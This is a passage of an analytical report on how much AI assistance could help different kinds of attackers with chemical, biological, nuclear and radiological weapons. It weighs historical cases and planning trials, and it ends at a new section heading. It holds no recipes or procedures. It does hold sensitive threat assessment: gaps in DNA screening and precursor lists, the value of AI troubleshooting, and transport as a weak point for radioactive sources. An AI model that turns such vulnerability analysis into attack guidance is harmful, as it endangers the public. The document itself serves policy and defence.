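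Jogalekar writes that these tools make the misuse of nerve agents "marginally but consequentially more probable", but he does not predict a wave of home laboratories. He says that no amateur attempt to make a nerve agent is publicly known, and he credits precursor controls for this. A lack of interest could explain it just as well, so the absence of known attempts is weak evidence that the controls work.

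The OPCW has studied the question for the past two years. It and Morocco held a conference on AI in October 2024, and a working group of its scientific advisers started in January 2025, according to an OPCW (2025) note. Slides from the OPCW (2026) show that the group asked what AI makes newly possible and what signs of misuse to look for. One of its four subgroups covered prediction, synthesis and production.

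The group published its report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in March. Its work also covers how the OPCW could use AI itself. Jogalekar similarly recommends that regulators use the same software to find gaps in their lists and to assess chemicals by their effects as well as their structure. But the group can only advise, and the member states decide whether to change the schedules.

### What this means for each kind of attacker

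AI probably does little to help untrained individuals make military agents, because they would still lack precursors, laboratory skill and a safe way to handle the product. They need less help with industrial chemicals, and criminals without an advanced education have already killed people with toxic substances. In planning trials, Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift for chemical plans, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports no significant uplift for teams of two planning chemical or biological attacks with Meta's model. Neither trial tested laboratory work, and the second used a model that is now old.

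Among people without advanced training, insiders are the most worrying, mainly because of their access. A worker who handles toxic industrial chemicals every day often knows what they do and how to handle them safely. AI might suggest a target or a way to avoid notice, but the worker has already overcome the main obstacle, getting the chemicals, without it.

Trained individuals and small groups probably gain more from AI assistance than untrained ones, particularly with military agents. A chemist can tell when a chatbot's answer is wrong, act on a good one and handle dangerous substances with less risk. If software weakens precursor controls, a chemist would also be much better able to exploit that. The claim that trained attackers gain more is an inference from what past attackers lacked, since neither planning trial measured what a qualified chemist could do in a laboratory. Even a skilled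 chemist would have to produce enough of the agent and deliver it, which Aum found hard with far more people and money.

AI assistance would help an organised group most with production and delivery. Aum and the Islamic State both had material, people and somewhere to work, so good advice on those problems could have made their attacks deadlier. An organised group might therefore gain more than a lone chemist in absolute terms, although very few such groups exist. Such a group would also have to stay hidden for longer, and a large programme gives police and intelligence services more to find.

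States gain the least new capability, because a determined government can already hire chemists, make precursors and train soldiers. AI could still help them design new agents. Reinhold and colleagues expect interest in chemicals that incapacitate people without usually killing them, and a government could pass off work on these as research into medicines or riot control. They also warn that a state could hide a weapons project inside a company that claims to use AI for drug development. Trained chemists outside government therefore probably gain more new capability than states, but a state is far more likely to turn even a small improvement into a usable weapon.

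## Biological weapons: what past attempts and programmes show

If know-how is the scarce input for biological weapons, we would expect some well-funded, well-equipped groups to have failed without it. Aum Shinrikyo did fail, and even the Soviet Union struggled to move production between its own sites. But Aum also seems never to have obtained a harmful organism, so a lack of know-how was not its only problem. Scholars disagree about how much of this know-how people can put into words, and therefore about how much AI could supply.

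### Known plots and attacks

Gupta and colleagues cite 89 biological plots from the POICN database, using the same rules as for the chemical plots. Attackers released an agent in 23 of them (26%), compared with 55% of the chemical plots. Four of the releases caused ten or more casualties, and none caused 100 or more.

Biological plotters were therefore about half as likely as chemical plotters to release anything. The difference could be due to a lack of know-how, a lack of material or earlier arrests, and the counts alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

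The absence of large biological attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. About 5% of chemical releases caused 100 or more casualties. If biological releases were equally likely to cause that many, there would still be a 30% chance that none of 23 releases did.

Gupta and colleagues needed an estimate of how often real biological plots cause mass casualties, but the observed rate was zero, which they could not use. They instead used the four attacks with ten or more casualties and treated 4% as a reasonable upper bound. A standard rule of thumb gives a similar figure. If something has happened in none of n cases, its true rate is probably below 3/n, which here is 3.4%.

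The POICN database starts in 1990, so it leaves out the largest known case. In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee movement, a religious commune in Oregon, contaminated food in local restaurants with bacteria, hoping to keep voters away from a county election. About 750 people fell ill, and nobody died. The finding of "no attack with 100 or more casualties" is therefore true only of the years the database covers.

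The Rajneeshee case shows that a crude attack can make hundreds of people ill without advanced science. But food poisoning is far less serious than the mass deaths most people fear from biological weapons. The commune also had its own medical staff and laboratory, so it was closer to an organised group than to a lone amateur.

### Aum's biological programme

Aum spent millions of dollars on its unconventional weapons and built substantial facilities for them. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Philipp Bleek, writing for NTI, calls Aum's the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet discovered.

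Aum Shinrikyo released biological material repeatedly between 1990 and 1993 but, as far as anyone knows, harmed nobody. Even members who accidentally exposed themselves reported no ill effects. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

The cult's chief biologist had trained on viruses, but the programme worked with bacteria. He had a general scientific education but lacked the hands-on experience the work required. The cult seems never to have found out why its attacks had no effect. Bleek considered the causes somewhat ambiguous even after researchers had interviewed its members.

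Bad management made it harder for Aum to learn from failure, and a chatbot can't diagnose a failure that nobody will admit. Aum's leaders often exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please Asahara, according to Global Security Newswire, and fear of the police led the cult to shelve its programmes several times.

Bleek's account also gives some reason to doubt that lack of knowledge was what held Aum back. He thinks the cult most likely never had a harmful strain of either organism it worked with, and that obtaining an agent is probably the greatest hurdle to bioterrorism. Aum avoided legitimate culture collections, which keep microorganisms and supply them to researchers, apparently because it feared police could trace an order.

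Aum was short of both material and knowledge. Bleek expects that the cult would have struggled to grow and spread a harmful organism even if it had obtained one. In the weakest-link model, removing one of these shortages would have left it stuck at the next. Aum's failure is evidence that money and a few scientists are not enough, but it doesn't establish that better advice alone would have changed the outcome.

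### The 2001 anthrax letters

In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and members of Congress. The attacks killed five people and made 17 others ill. The US Justice Department closed the case in 2010 after concluding that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious-disease research institute, had acted alone. According to documents collected in *The Anthrax Files* (Rockwood, 2011), Ivins had custody of a flask whose contents the FBI later identified as the parent material of the anthrax in the letters.

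Ivins died in 2008, before any trial. The FBI had asked for an outside review of its scientific methods, and the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) cast doubt on the government's conclusion.

If the FBI was right, one insider did what Aum, a rich organisation with many more people, could not. He had both dangerous material and years of relevant experience, so the case can't show which mattered more. A chatbot would probably have added little to either. If someone else sent the letters, the comparison is much weaker, though the sender still had material that Aum apparently never managed to get.

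The letters don't show the most harm an insider could do, because nobody knows how many people the sender meant to hurt. It is also unclear whether the letters belong in POICN, because that depends on whether the sender had an ideological motive.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had none of Aum's shortages. Its biological weapons programme was by far the largest any country has run, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. It began in the 1920s and expanded massively in the 1970s, just as the country signed the treaty banning such weapons. Another Federation of American Scientists account puts its peak workforce at between 25,000 and 32,000 people.

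It still had trouble repeating its own work. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, describes two such cases in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and a smallpox weapon, then sent detailed protocols and samples to the production plants. Staff there could not make either weapon until the designers came to help.

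The anthrax plant in Kazakhstan took five years to succeed. Its staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only by working alongside the visiting scientists, and adapting the process to the new site took another three years of experiments. The weapon they made differed from the original.

Material, money and written instructions were in place, so this case is much clearer evidence than Aum's failure that a lack of know-how can stop a project. It involved one disease that spreads between people and one that does not, which suggests that the problem was not limited to either kind.

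But the visiting scientists both demonstrated the work and answered questions about what was going wrong. A written protocol can do neither, while an AI model can answer at least some of those questions. We therefore can't tell from the Soviet case how much of the missing know-how a model could have provided. The plants were also working on an industrial scale, which a small group might not need.

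The Soviet Union eventually produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria despite the difficulty, according to the scholarly forum ISSF's review of Ouagrham-Gormley's book. A lack of know-how delayed the Soviet government, which could keep paying for years of failed experiments. The same delay could end a project run by people with less money and more reason to fear discovery.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

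Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel are closely associated with the view that tacit knowledge is a major barrier to biological weapons. They were responding to a common belief that simpler techniques and the availability of organisms in nature had made such weapons easy to develop. Adalja (2015) recalls in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* that this belief led a US commission in 2008 to predict an attack by 2013 with a weapon of mass destruction, most likely a biological one. Adalja credits Vogel's book with identifying the role of tacit knowledge.

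Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that a programme's success depends heavily on its management and on how well its people share what they know. Secrecy keeps colleagues from talking freely, so they can't learn much from each other. She found the same difficulties in large state programmes and in smaller ones such as Aum's.

Her later article applies the argument to AI. Some tacit knowledge exists only in a team and disappears when the team breaks up. Organisations also develop their own ways of working, which affect how well people learn. Other tacit knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not realise that a habit of theirs is essential to an experiment, and a chatbot cannot pass on a habit that nobody has noticed. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* makes a similar point about the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate laboratory work requires.

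Even correct instructions need adapting, because equipment, supplies and local conditions differ between laboratories. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that experts can adapt them and tell when an AI model has made a critical mistake, but beginners can't. Even experts have to test the model's suggestions in the laboratory. New tools also create problems that take new expertise to solve, according to a George Mason University (2024) summary of her views.

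In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that tacit knowledge offers little protection. They break technical work into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and say that language models can describe each one in words. They then discussed producing a live virus from synthetic DNA with three models from 2024, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance.

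Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist with no real scientific training who made explosives and built a bomb using information from the internet. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher's summary of their argument, says he needed more than written instructions because he had to choose between alternatives and keep solving unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

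Breivik's case is good evidence that a determined amateur can teach himself difficult technical work, but it is much weaker evidence about biology, because explosives are chemistry, while living organisms can die, change or become contaminated. His manifesto also advocated biological weapons, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained the organism he wrote about or the means to produce it. He may never have seriously tried.

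The example also raises a difficulty for the claim about AI, because Breivik managed with the internet, years before ChatGPT. If written sources are enough for a determined person, AI adds less to what they could already do with a search engine. Brent and McKelvey's argument supports a large uplift only if AI supplies something that online sources don't, or supplies the same information so much faster that more people finish.

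The disagreement is partly about what "tacit knowledge" means. If it means knowledge that nobody can put into words, AI can't supply it, and the question is how much of it the work requires. But AI may supply a lot of it if the term means knowledge that scientists haven't yet written down. Ouagrham-Gormley says her opponents define it too narrowly, as a set of laboratory tips, though she accepts that people can put some of it into words.

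Others expect a partial effect. The Belfer Center at Harvard thinks AI models can help people troubleshoot and can replace some knowledge that once required decades of experience. An article from the University of Cambridge suggests that AI may not transform the risk but could still gradually lower the barrier, particularly as biotechnology becomes more automated. A partial effect seems most plausible given the historical evidence, which shows that know-how mattered but rarely shows which kind.

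### Why troubleshooting differs from looking up facts

A search engine can find a fact because it is usually the same for everyone who looks it up. Troubleshooting starts from a problem in one person's laboratory. The person has to notice the problem, think of possible causes, test one and use the result to decide what to try next. No web page describes that exact situation, but an AI model can use the person's description to suggest which causes to check first.

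Suppose an experiment can fail for eight equally plausible reasons, and each takes two weeks to check. Someone checking them in random order would need 4.5 checks on average to find the right one. If good advice cut that to two, it would save five weeks per failure, or almost a year over ten failures. These numbers are invented, but they show how advice could save a lot of time even if it contained no secret information.

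AI may be more useful in biology than in chemistry because organisms are less predictable than chemicals. People who work with organisms need to troubleshoot more often, and a search engine is a poor substitute for an experienced colleague when they do. In chemistry, more of the necessary knowledge is in the recipe, which people could already look up without AI.

The benefit depends on the user, though. A beginner is more likely than a trained biologist to miss the one sign that would explain a failure, or to describe it so badly that the model suggests the wrong cause.

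### What evidence would settle the dispute

The two sides disagree about whether a person who follows a model's advice will succeed. Conversations with a model can't settle that, so researchers have to test it by having people do practical work, as in some recent controlled trials.

A useful trial would repeat the Soviet transfer with a harmless organism. Researchers could send the same protocol and samples to many laboratories. Some would get only a search engine, some would also get an AI model, and others would get a visit from the scientists who wrote the protocol. Brent and McKelvey would be largely right if the laboratories with AI did about as well as those with visitors, while Ouagrham-Gormley would be largely right if they did no better than those with only a search engine. Including both beginners and trained biologists would show which of them AI helps.

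Ouagrham-Gormley proposes watching scientists use AI in their ordinary experiments to see where they get stuck and how they solve problems. This would be cheaper and more realistic, but without a comparison group it could not show how much of their success came from the AI.

Neither kind of study would cover a whole attack. Ouagrham-Gormley complains that most assessments stop at the first stage, although each later stage needs different skills and gives the organism another chance to die or become contaminated. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* called in 2024 for better studies of how access to information leads to real-world harm, and that link remains hard to test. Experts in discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that differences in biology between places and laboratories also make AI's contribution harder to measure. A result from a well-run laboratory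 might not hold in an attacker's improvised one.

### Access to organisms and synthetic DNA

Many countries restrict who may hold the most dangerous organisms, and culture collections check their customers. These controls can't work as well as controls on fissile material, because many disease-causing organisms occur in nature. Still, Aum's fear of being traced suggests that even imperfect controls can lead an attacker to choose a harder route.

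Controls on equipment can also increase the know-how an attacker needs. Ouagrham-Gormley points out that export controls force secret programmes to buy from several sources, and the equipment may not work well together. The programmes then have to do more experiments, which expose more gaps in their knowledge. AI might help with some of these problems, so export controls could protect less even if they still block the same sales.

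Gene synthesis is another possible route to some viruses, because companies make DNA to order for researchers and scientists can sometimes produce a live virus from its genetic sequence. Many companies screen orders by comparing the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking that the customer has a legitimate purpose. Brent and McKelvey's scenario starts with synthetic DNA bought from a company, so a refused order would stop it at the beginning, however good the model's advice was.

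Screening is far from complete, because not every company does it and the rules differ between countries. Like chemical control lists, it works best on threats that someone has already identified. It also does nothing about organisms that people obtain in other ways. For example, it would not have stopped the anthrax letters if the FBI was right about where the material came from.

### What this means for each kind of attacker

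How much AI helps also depends on whether the disease spreads between people. Anthrax does not, so an attacker has to expose each victim directly, and killing many people requires a large quantity and effective delivery. A contagious disease could in principle spread from a few infections, so large-scale production and delivery would matter less. Success would depend more on access and laboratory work, where AI can help more.

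None of the non-state cases described here involved a disease that spreads easily between people, so they are poor evidence about whether a small group could carry out an attack with one. A contagious disease could also kill the attackers and their supporters, which should deter most groups with political aims, though perhaps not a cult that wants to bring about the apocalypse.

Untrained individuals probably gain little practical ability with either kind of disease, because they lack laboratory skill and would struggle to judge a model's advice. They could attempt something as crude as the Rajneeshee poisoning, but that takes little knowledge to begin with. The dispute over tacit knowledge matters most for this group. If Brent and McKelvey are right, many more people could do the laboratory work for a contagious disease, and their main obstacle would become getting the organism or its DNA.

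Trained individuals and small groups probably gain the most new capability. AI could be useful to someone like Aum's chief biologist, who had trained in a neighbouring field and knew enough science to understand an explanation. If the disease doesn't spread, they would still have to produce and deliver it on a large scale, and AI may not help them much with that. If it is contagious, help in the laboratory could take them further, provided they could get the organism.

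Insiders with experience like Ivins's need AI least, because they already have the material and the skill. A technician who has access but has never done the relevant work could gain much more. Securing laboratories that hold dangerous viruses is therefore at least as important as restricting chatbots, particularly for contagious diseases.

An organised group could use AI to find out why its work keeps failing, which Aum never managed to do. For diseases that don't spread from person to person, such a group could use that help better than a lone biologist, because it can pay for production and delivery. For contagious diseases, the group's size is less of an advantage and makes the group easier for the police to find. In both cases, its members would have to report failures honestly and work well together.

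States can already hire experts and let them learn from each other for years. AI might still save a government some of the time that the Soviet Union lost in moving production between sites, especially if that government has few experienced scientists. This applies to both contagious and non-contagious diseases. A government has more reason to hesitate over a contagious disease, because it could spread back to its own population, but the Soviet Union produced smallpox despite that risk.

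## Nuclear and radiological weapons: what past attempts and material controls show

If the argument from scarce inputs is right, AI should give almost no help to a non-state group that wants a nuclear bomb, because the group can't get fissile material. But it could greatly help someone who already works with a radioactive source.

### A bomb designed from public sources

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists to design one without using classified information. Through this project, called the Nth Country Experiment, the laboratory wanted to learn what a small country could manage on its own. The National Security Archive (2025) has published newly declassified records of the experiment.

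David Dobson and David Pipkorn had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the open literature and the laboratory's computers, but they could communicate with the committee that oversaw them only in writing, so that nobody would give away an answer through a facial expression. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took about three years, part-time.

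The design then went through a hypothetical test. Dobson recalled that James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly on the scale of Hiroshima.

This is good evidence that a lack of secret design information would not stop a capable team, and these physicists did this work decades before search engines or chatbots existed. But all three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. Some experts also doubted the design, according to the Nuclear Museum. The government has blacked out so much of the official critique that outsiders can't tell how serious the objections were.

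AI might help a less talented team design a bomb, or help a talented one do it sooner, but either team would still lack the materials to build it. *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment 1967* (2012) points out that designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with producing the fissile material, making the parts and assembling them without dying. In the experiment's own cost estimate, the imaginary country's biggest expense was making the fissile material, which would have taken several hundred staff.

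### Why non-state groups depend on theft or transfer

Mined uranium contains too little of the isotope that can sustain an explosion, and concentrating it takes a large, specialised plant. Plutonium is made in reactors, and extracting it from used fuel takes a separate plant that can handle intense radiation. These facilities are expensive and take years to build, and satellites and inspectors look for them, so a non-state group could hardly build one in secret.

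Such a group would have to steal the material or persuade someone inside a state to hand it over. As far as anyone knows, neither Aum Shinrikyo nor al-Qaeda, the two best-known groups that wanted a bomb, got enough material to make one. There is therefore no known case of a group that had the material and failed only because it lacked a design. Such a case would be the strongest evidence that design knowledge matters.

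Gupta and colleagues cite a non-public database of 23 known thefts or rogue transfers of high-threat nuclear material. Authorities recovered the material in 19 of them. Gupta and colleagues use the other four cases, or 17%, as a rough success rate for theft and smuggling. The actual rate may be lower, since the unrecovered material may never have reached a buyer.

However, the database can't include undetected thefts, which would all count as successes for the thief. Bunn and Sagan write in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, someone took bulk material and nobody realised it was missing. Such a theft enters the record only when the material turns up, so recovered material is probably overrepresented. Nobody knows how many thefts went undetected, but if there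 were ten, the thieves would have kept the material in 14 of 33 cases, or 42%.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, keeps a database of incidents reported by states. The confirmed trafficking cases from 1993 to 2018 included 12 with highly enriched uranium and two with plutonium (IAEA, 2019). Bunn cites about 18 confirmed cases for 1993 to 2007 alone, probably because his figure also covers losses with no proven link to trafficking.

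Most seizures involved only grams, while a bomb requires kilograms. The last seizure of kilograms was in 1994, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Most traffickers are opportunists with little planning or technical skill, and some try to sell material that isn't radioactive. The number of successful sales is unknown.

AI might help a trafficker plan, but it can't create fissile material that nobody is selling. A war or the collapse of a government could change access to that material far more than AI could. After the 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities, the IAEA asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and said inspections urgently needed to restart (IAEA, 2026). Until inspectors can account for a stock of uranium, they can't tell whether someone has taken any of it.

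### What a state still has to learn

A state can build its own plants to make fissile material, so it faces different obstacles. Political choice is one reason few states have the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are nine today. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) count about ten technologically advanced states that know how to make fissile material and have not built a weapon. AI would not remove what is stopping these states.

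States that do try to build nuclear weapons need a lot of practical skill. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing them. They say that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, later designers would partly have to reinvent the bomb instead of copying it.

According to an article in The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller during the Second World War that he shouldn't join Los Alamos, the laboratory set up to design the atomic bomb, because the work would be too simple. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them on engineering problems that were harder than the physicists had expected.

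The Nth Country Experiment, where three people were enough, contradicts this less than it seems to, because it provides strong evidence about design but very little about construction. Dobson and Selden already knew that a bomb was possible, had two decades of published physics to read, and never had to make any parts. Frank told officials that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that passing on real understanding is much harder.

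The case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, better shows what a state gains from outside help. Khan worked for a Dutch company in the 1970s, took knowledge of uranium enrichment home, and helped build Pakistan's programme. His network later sold equipment and plans to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya bought parts and a bomb design, but it had few experienced engineers and had made no material for a bomb when it gave up in 2003. Iran, with a much larger technical workforce, used what it bought to build a working enrichment industry.

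The comparison is imperfect because the two countries also differed in how long they kept trying and how much pressure they faced, but it suggests that designs and equipment help a state much more if it already has engineers. The same is probably true of AI, since engineers whose machine keeps breaking down can describe the fault and test the suggestions, while a government with no machines or engineers doesn't yet have anything to ask about.

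Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a state needs besides the will to build a bomb, including fissile material, processing plants, money, institutions that can manage a large construction project, physicists, chemists, other specialists and computing power. AI could do some of the specialists' work, make calculations easier and help managers plan, but it can't replace the plants or the material.

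*Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge, which includes knowledge that people could write down but haven't. So AI might supply some of it, as it might in biology. Secrecy makes that harder in nuclear work, and a state that wanted to train a model on its own failed experiments would need records of them.

AI could also help a state with procurement by finding suppliers and handling the heavy paperwork of buying through middlemen. But purchases leave records. According to Allison and Herzog, the exposure of Khan's network led governments to combine trade and shipping data in new ways, and intelligence agencies now use software to search such data for illicit purchases. AI therefore helps both buyers and investigators, and there is no good evidence yet about which gains more.

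### Whether AI would help a state hide a programme

Allison and Herzog worry that AI will make secret nuclear programmes harder to detect. Their results come from a mathematical model whose numbers they mostly chose themselves, not from testing a language model or studying a real programme that used one. They describe the mathematical model as a way to structure the problem, not to predict the future.

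In the model, a score P measures how well states that want a secret bomb can evade detection, and a score D measures how well inspectors and intelligence agencies can detect them. P starts at 20 and rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, while D starts at 50 and rises in two steps to 59. Detection is almost certain when D is much higher than P, but the chance falls to 10% when P is much higher than D.

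The model also needs a rate at which states start secret programmes. Allison and Herzog assume ten capable states, each with a 0.5% chance per year of starting one, which gives 0.05 programmes a year, or one every 20 years. They note that this is close to the historical rate of two new secret programmes discovered since 1991. But that count excludes programmes that went undetected, and the model is supposed to estimate how many of those there are.

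They then ran three scenarios with different speeds of AI progress. The table adds the time at which P overtakes D, calculated from their formulas.

| Scenario | Initial doubling time of P | P overtakes D after | Expected undetected attempts in ten years | The same, with heavy investment in detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 3 years | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.13 |
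| Transformative AI | 7 months | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 0.39 |

These results mostly reflect how soon Allison and Herzog assume that evasion will overtake detection. Once P has overtaken D, about nine attempts in ten soon go undetected, so the expected number of undetected attempts is roughly 0.05 × 0.9 × the years remaining. For limited AI this is 0.05 × 0.9 × 3.7, or 0.17, which matches the published figure. The same calculation gives 0.25 and 0.40 for the other two scenarios.

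The most striking result is that heavy investment in detection barely helps against the fastest AI progress. This also comes from the chosen numbers, because the investment raises D only to 82 while P can approach 120. The seven-month doubling time comes from measurements of general AI capabilities, and the paper gives no evidence that a state's ability to hide an enrichment plant would grow as fast.

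Allison and Herzog also consider what would happen if more states tried because detection was weak. In the fastest scenario, this raises the expected number from 0.40 to 1.44, or to 0.90 with the investment in detection. They chose the size of this effect because it seemed plausible, and acknowledge that it has no precedent.

The published mathematics has mistakes too. One version of the detection formula has the wrong sign, so detection becomes more likely as P pulls ahead when it should become less likely. Another version has the right sign, and the main results are consistent with it. The paper also says that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. In its own formula, the risk is proportional to one minus that minimum, so it would fall by only about 6%.

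The paper is more convincing about what a state can physically hide. Making fissile material requires large facilities or gives off detectable emissions, while the final work on a weapon can happen in small, scattered workshops. Advice from an AI model does not hide an enrichment plant. Allison and Herzog think that AI combined with 3D printing might reduce the need for conspicuous factories, which would make concealment much easier, but they offer no test of this.

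They also respond to the scholar Montgomery, who thinks states may struggle to absorb new technologies into nuclear programmes. They reply that commercial AI is so common that most states will already have people who know how to use it. This is probably true, but knowing how to use a chatbot is a small part of running a nuclear plant. Their claim about detection remains a reasonable but untested worry.

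### Which attackers AI helps with nuclear weapons

Untrained individuals, trained individuals and small groups gain no practical nuclear capability from AI, because they have no route to fissile material. A physicist could produce a better design with a chatbot than without one, but could not build the weapon without that material.

Insiders at facilities that hold fissile material are the most important exception among individuals. They can already reach the material and often know the security system. AI might help them plan a theft, but they would still need to steal a large amount, either at once or in many small thefts, and hand it to someone who could build a weapon. An insider is therefore more dangerous as a supplier than as a bomb-maker, and better security at the facility would reduce the risk more than restrictions on chatbots would.

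An organised group gains almost nothing from AI while it lacks fissile material. If it did obtain enough, engineering would become its main problem, and AI could help with some of that. Selden thought a terrorist group could build a bomb if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. AI might reduce the expertise such a group needs. This risk is small and depends on a theft or transfer of material first, but governments can't ignore it because a nuclear explosion would do so much harm.

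Only state programmes could use AI for nuclear weapons without first stealing something. AI would probably save them time, and it should save the most for a state that has engineers and some nuclear industry but lacks experience with weapons. Established nuclear powers have already solved most of the problems AI could help with. A state with no nuclear industry would still have to spend years building one, and other governments would have many chances to notice.

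### Radiological plots

None of this applies to radiological weapons, because their material is much easier to find. According to Physics Today, states reported 4,626 incidents to the IAEA from 1993 to 2025, of which 14% involved nuclear material and 60% involved other radioactive material. Most of the incidents had no malicious purpose, and only about 8% were likely to involve trafficking or malicious use.

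The POICN database contains very few successful radiological attacks, which suggests that access to material is not the only obstacle. Gupta and colleagues count 42 radiological plots in which someone apparently meant to release material. Only three (7%) led to a release, compared with 55% of chemical plots and 26% of biological plots. None of the three releases caused 100 or more casualties, though one caused 50.

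These counts are consistent with the idea that plotters struggle to get a radioactive source, but they don't show which of the 42 had access to one. Some may have had a source and been afraid to handle it. Others may have lost interest when they learned how little direct harm a dirty bomb usually does, or the police may have caught them early. A record of what each plotter had when the plot ended would test the idea much better.

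The absence of mass casualties is even weaker evidence. If a radiological release had the same 5% chance of causing 100 casualties as a chemical one, three releases would have an 86% chance of producing no such event. Gupta and colleagues set 2% as a reasonable upper bound for mass-casualty plots, but they based it on the only event with 50 casualties, and one event is very little evidence for any rate.

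### Contamination, disruption and mass death

Killing many people with radiation is much harder than making a street unusable, because radioactive material can contaminate a place without giving anyone there a dangerous dose. Spreading the material over a wider area dilutes it. A person's risk depends on how much material reaches them and how long they stay, and they can reduce both by leaving and washing.

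In *The danger of radiological terrorism*, Bunn (2018) calls dirty bombs "weapons of mass disruption" and says the disruption and cleanup could cost tens of billions of dollars.

In 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a radioactive source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open without knowing what it was. Four people died, about 250 were contaminated, and the authorities screened more than 100,000 for radiation. The accident shows that a single source can frighten a whole city while killing very few people, but it is weak evidence of how well a deliberate attack would work.

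The definition of success matters more for radiological weapons than for other weapons. An attacker who wants to kill hundreds of people will probably fail even with a radioactive source, but one who wants to close a business district might succeed with a crude device. Studies that look only for attacks with 100 or more casualties, such as the one by Gupta and colleagues, could miss most of the damage radiological weapons are likely to cause. AI could matter more for disruption than for mass death, because a disruptive attack has fewer difficult technical steps.

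### Keeping radioactive sources secure

Governments can't lock up radioactive sources the way they lock up fissile material, because doctors and engineers need them. Instead, they license the owners and set stricter rules for more dangerous sources. The IAEA ranks sources in five categories by how badly they could hurt someone who handled them without protection. Only the most dangerous justify armoured rooms, alarms and background checks. Weaker sources are in many more places, but they do less harm.

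Radioactive sources are particularly vulnerable to theft during transport. The IAEA's database includes 730 thefts or attempted thefts since 1993, and more than half took place during authorised transport, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). In the past decade the share was nearly 70%. In more than half of the transport thefts, the material is still missing, according to Physics Today. By comparison, authorities recovered the material in 19 of the 23 known cases involving high-threat nuclear material.

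Reporting to the database is voluntary, so the true numbers could be higher. In 2024, 32 of the 145 participating states reported incidents, according to the IAEA (2025). The others may have had nothing to report, or they may have missed or withheld incidents. The agency judged that three of the year's 147 incidents were likely to involve trafficking or malicious use, and it had too little information to judge another 21.

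Owners also lose radioactive sources or throw them away improperly, and some end up in scrap metal. Better disposal would remove material that nobody is guarding. Hospitals and factories can replace some sources with machines that produce radiation only when switched on, so there is no radioactive material to steal. These measures work whether or not an attacker has AI help, and they would matter more if AI made the rest of an attack easier.

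### Which attackers AI helps with radiological weapons

An untrained individual without a radioactive source would probably gain little from AI beyond a better plan, since the radiological uplift in Gupta and colleagues' trial was only in written plans. If the person found a source, AI could help them more than it would with a nuclear or biological weapon, because a radiological weapon requires less production work. They could also injure themselves before hurting anyone else.

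Trained individuals and small groups are better able than untrained ones to handle a radioactive source and recognise bad advice. Many people with this training also work near radioactive material, so they may be insiders as well. A trained person without access still has to obtain the material, just as an untrained person does, and AI can add less to what they already know.

Insiders probably gain the most from AI assistance, particularly those with access to radioactive sources but little scientific training. A driver or maintenance worker may be able to reach a source without understanding what it could do, whereas a radiation safety officer already knows. AI could therefore give the driver a new capability while only making things somewhat easier for the safety officer. Because so many thefts happen in transport, checks on the people who move sources are an obvious priority.

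An organised group has more people to share the work than an individual does, and it could recruit an insider or steal a radioactive source. AI might help it plan the operation and judge what a particular source could do, but would probably add only modestly to its capability, because the group could hire someone with radiation training. A wealthy group might still cause far more disruption than an individual by attacking several places.

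States gain almost nothing from AI assistance with radiological weapons. They can already make or buy radioactive material and employ people who understand it, and a dirty bomb is of little military use to a government with conventional weapons. The best-known suspected state use of radioactive material against a person was the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer, in London in 2006. A British public inquiry concluded that Russia's security service had probably directed the killing. Such an operation depends on specialised material and trained agents, which states had long before AI.

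## A controlled trial of attack planning across all four weapon types

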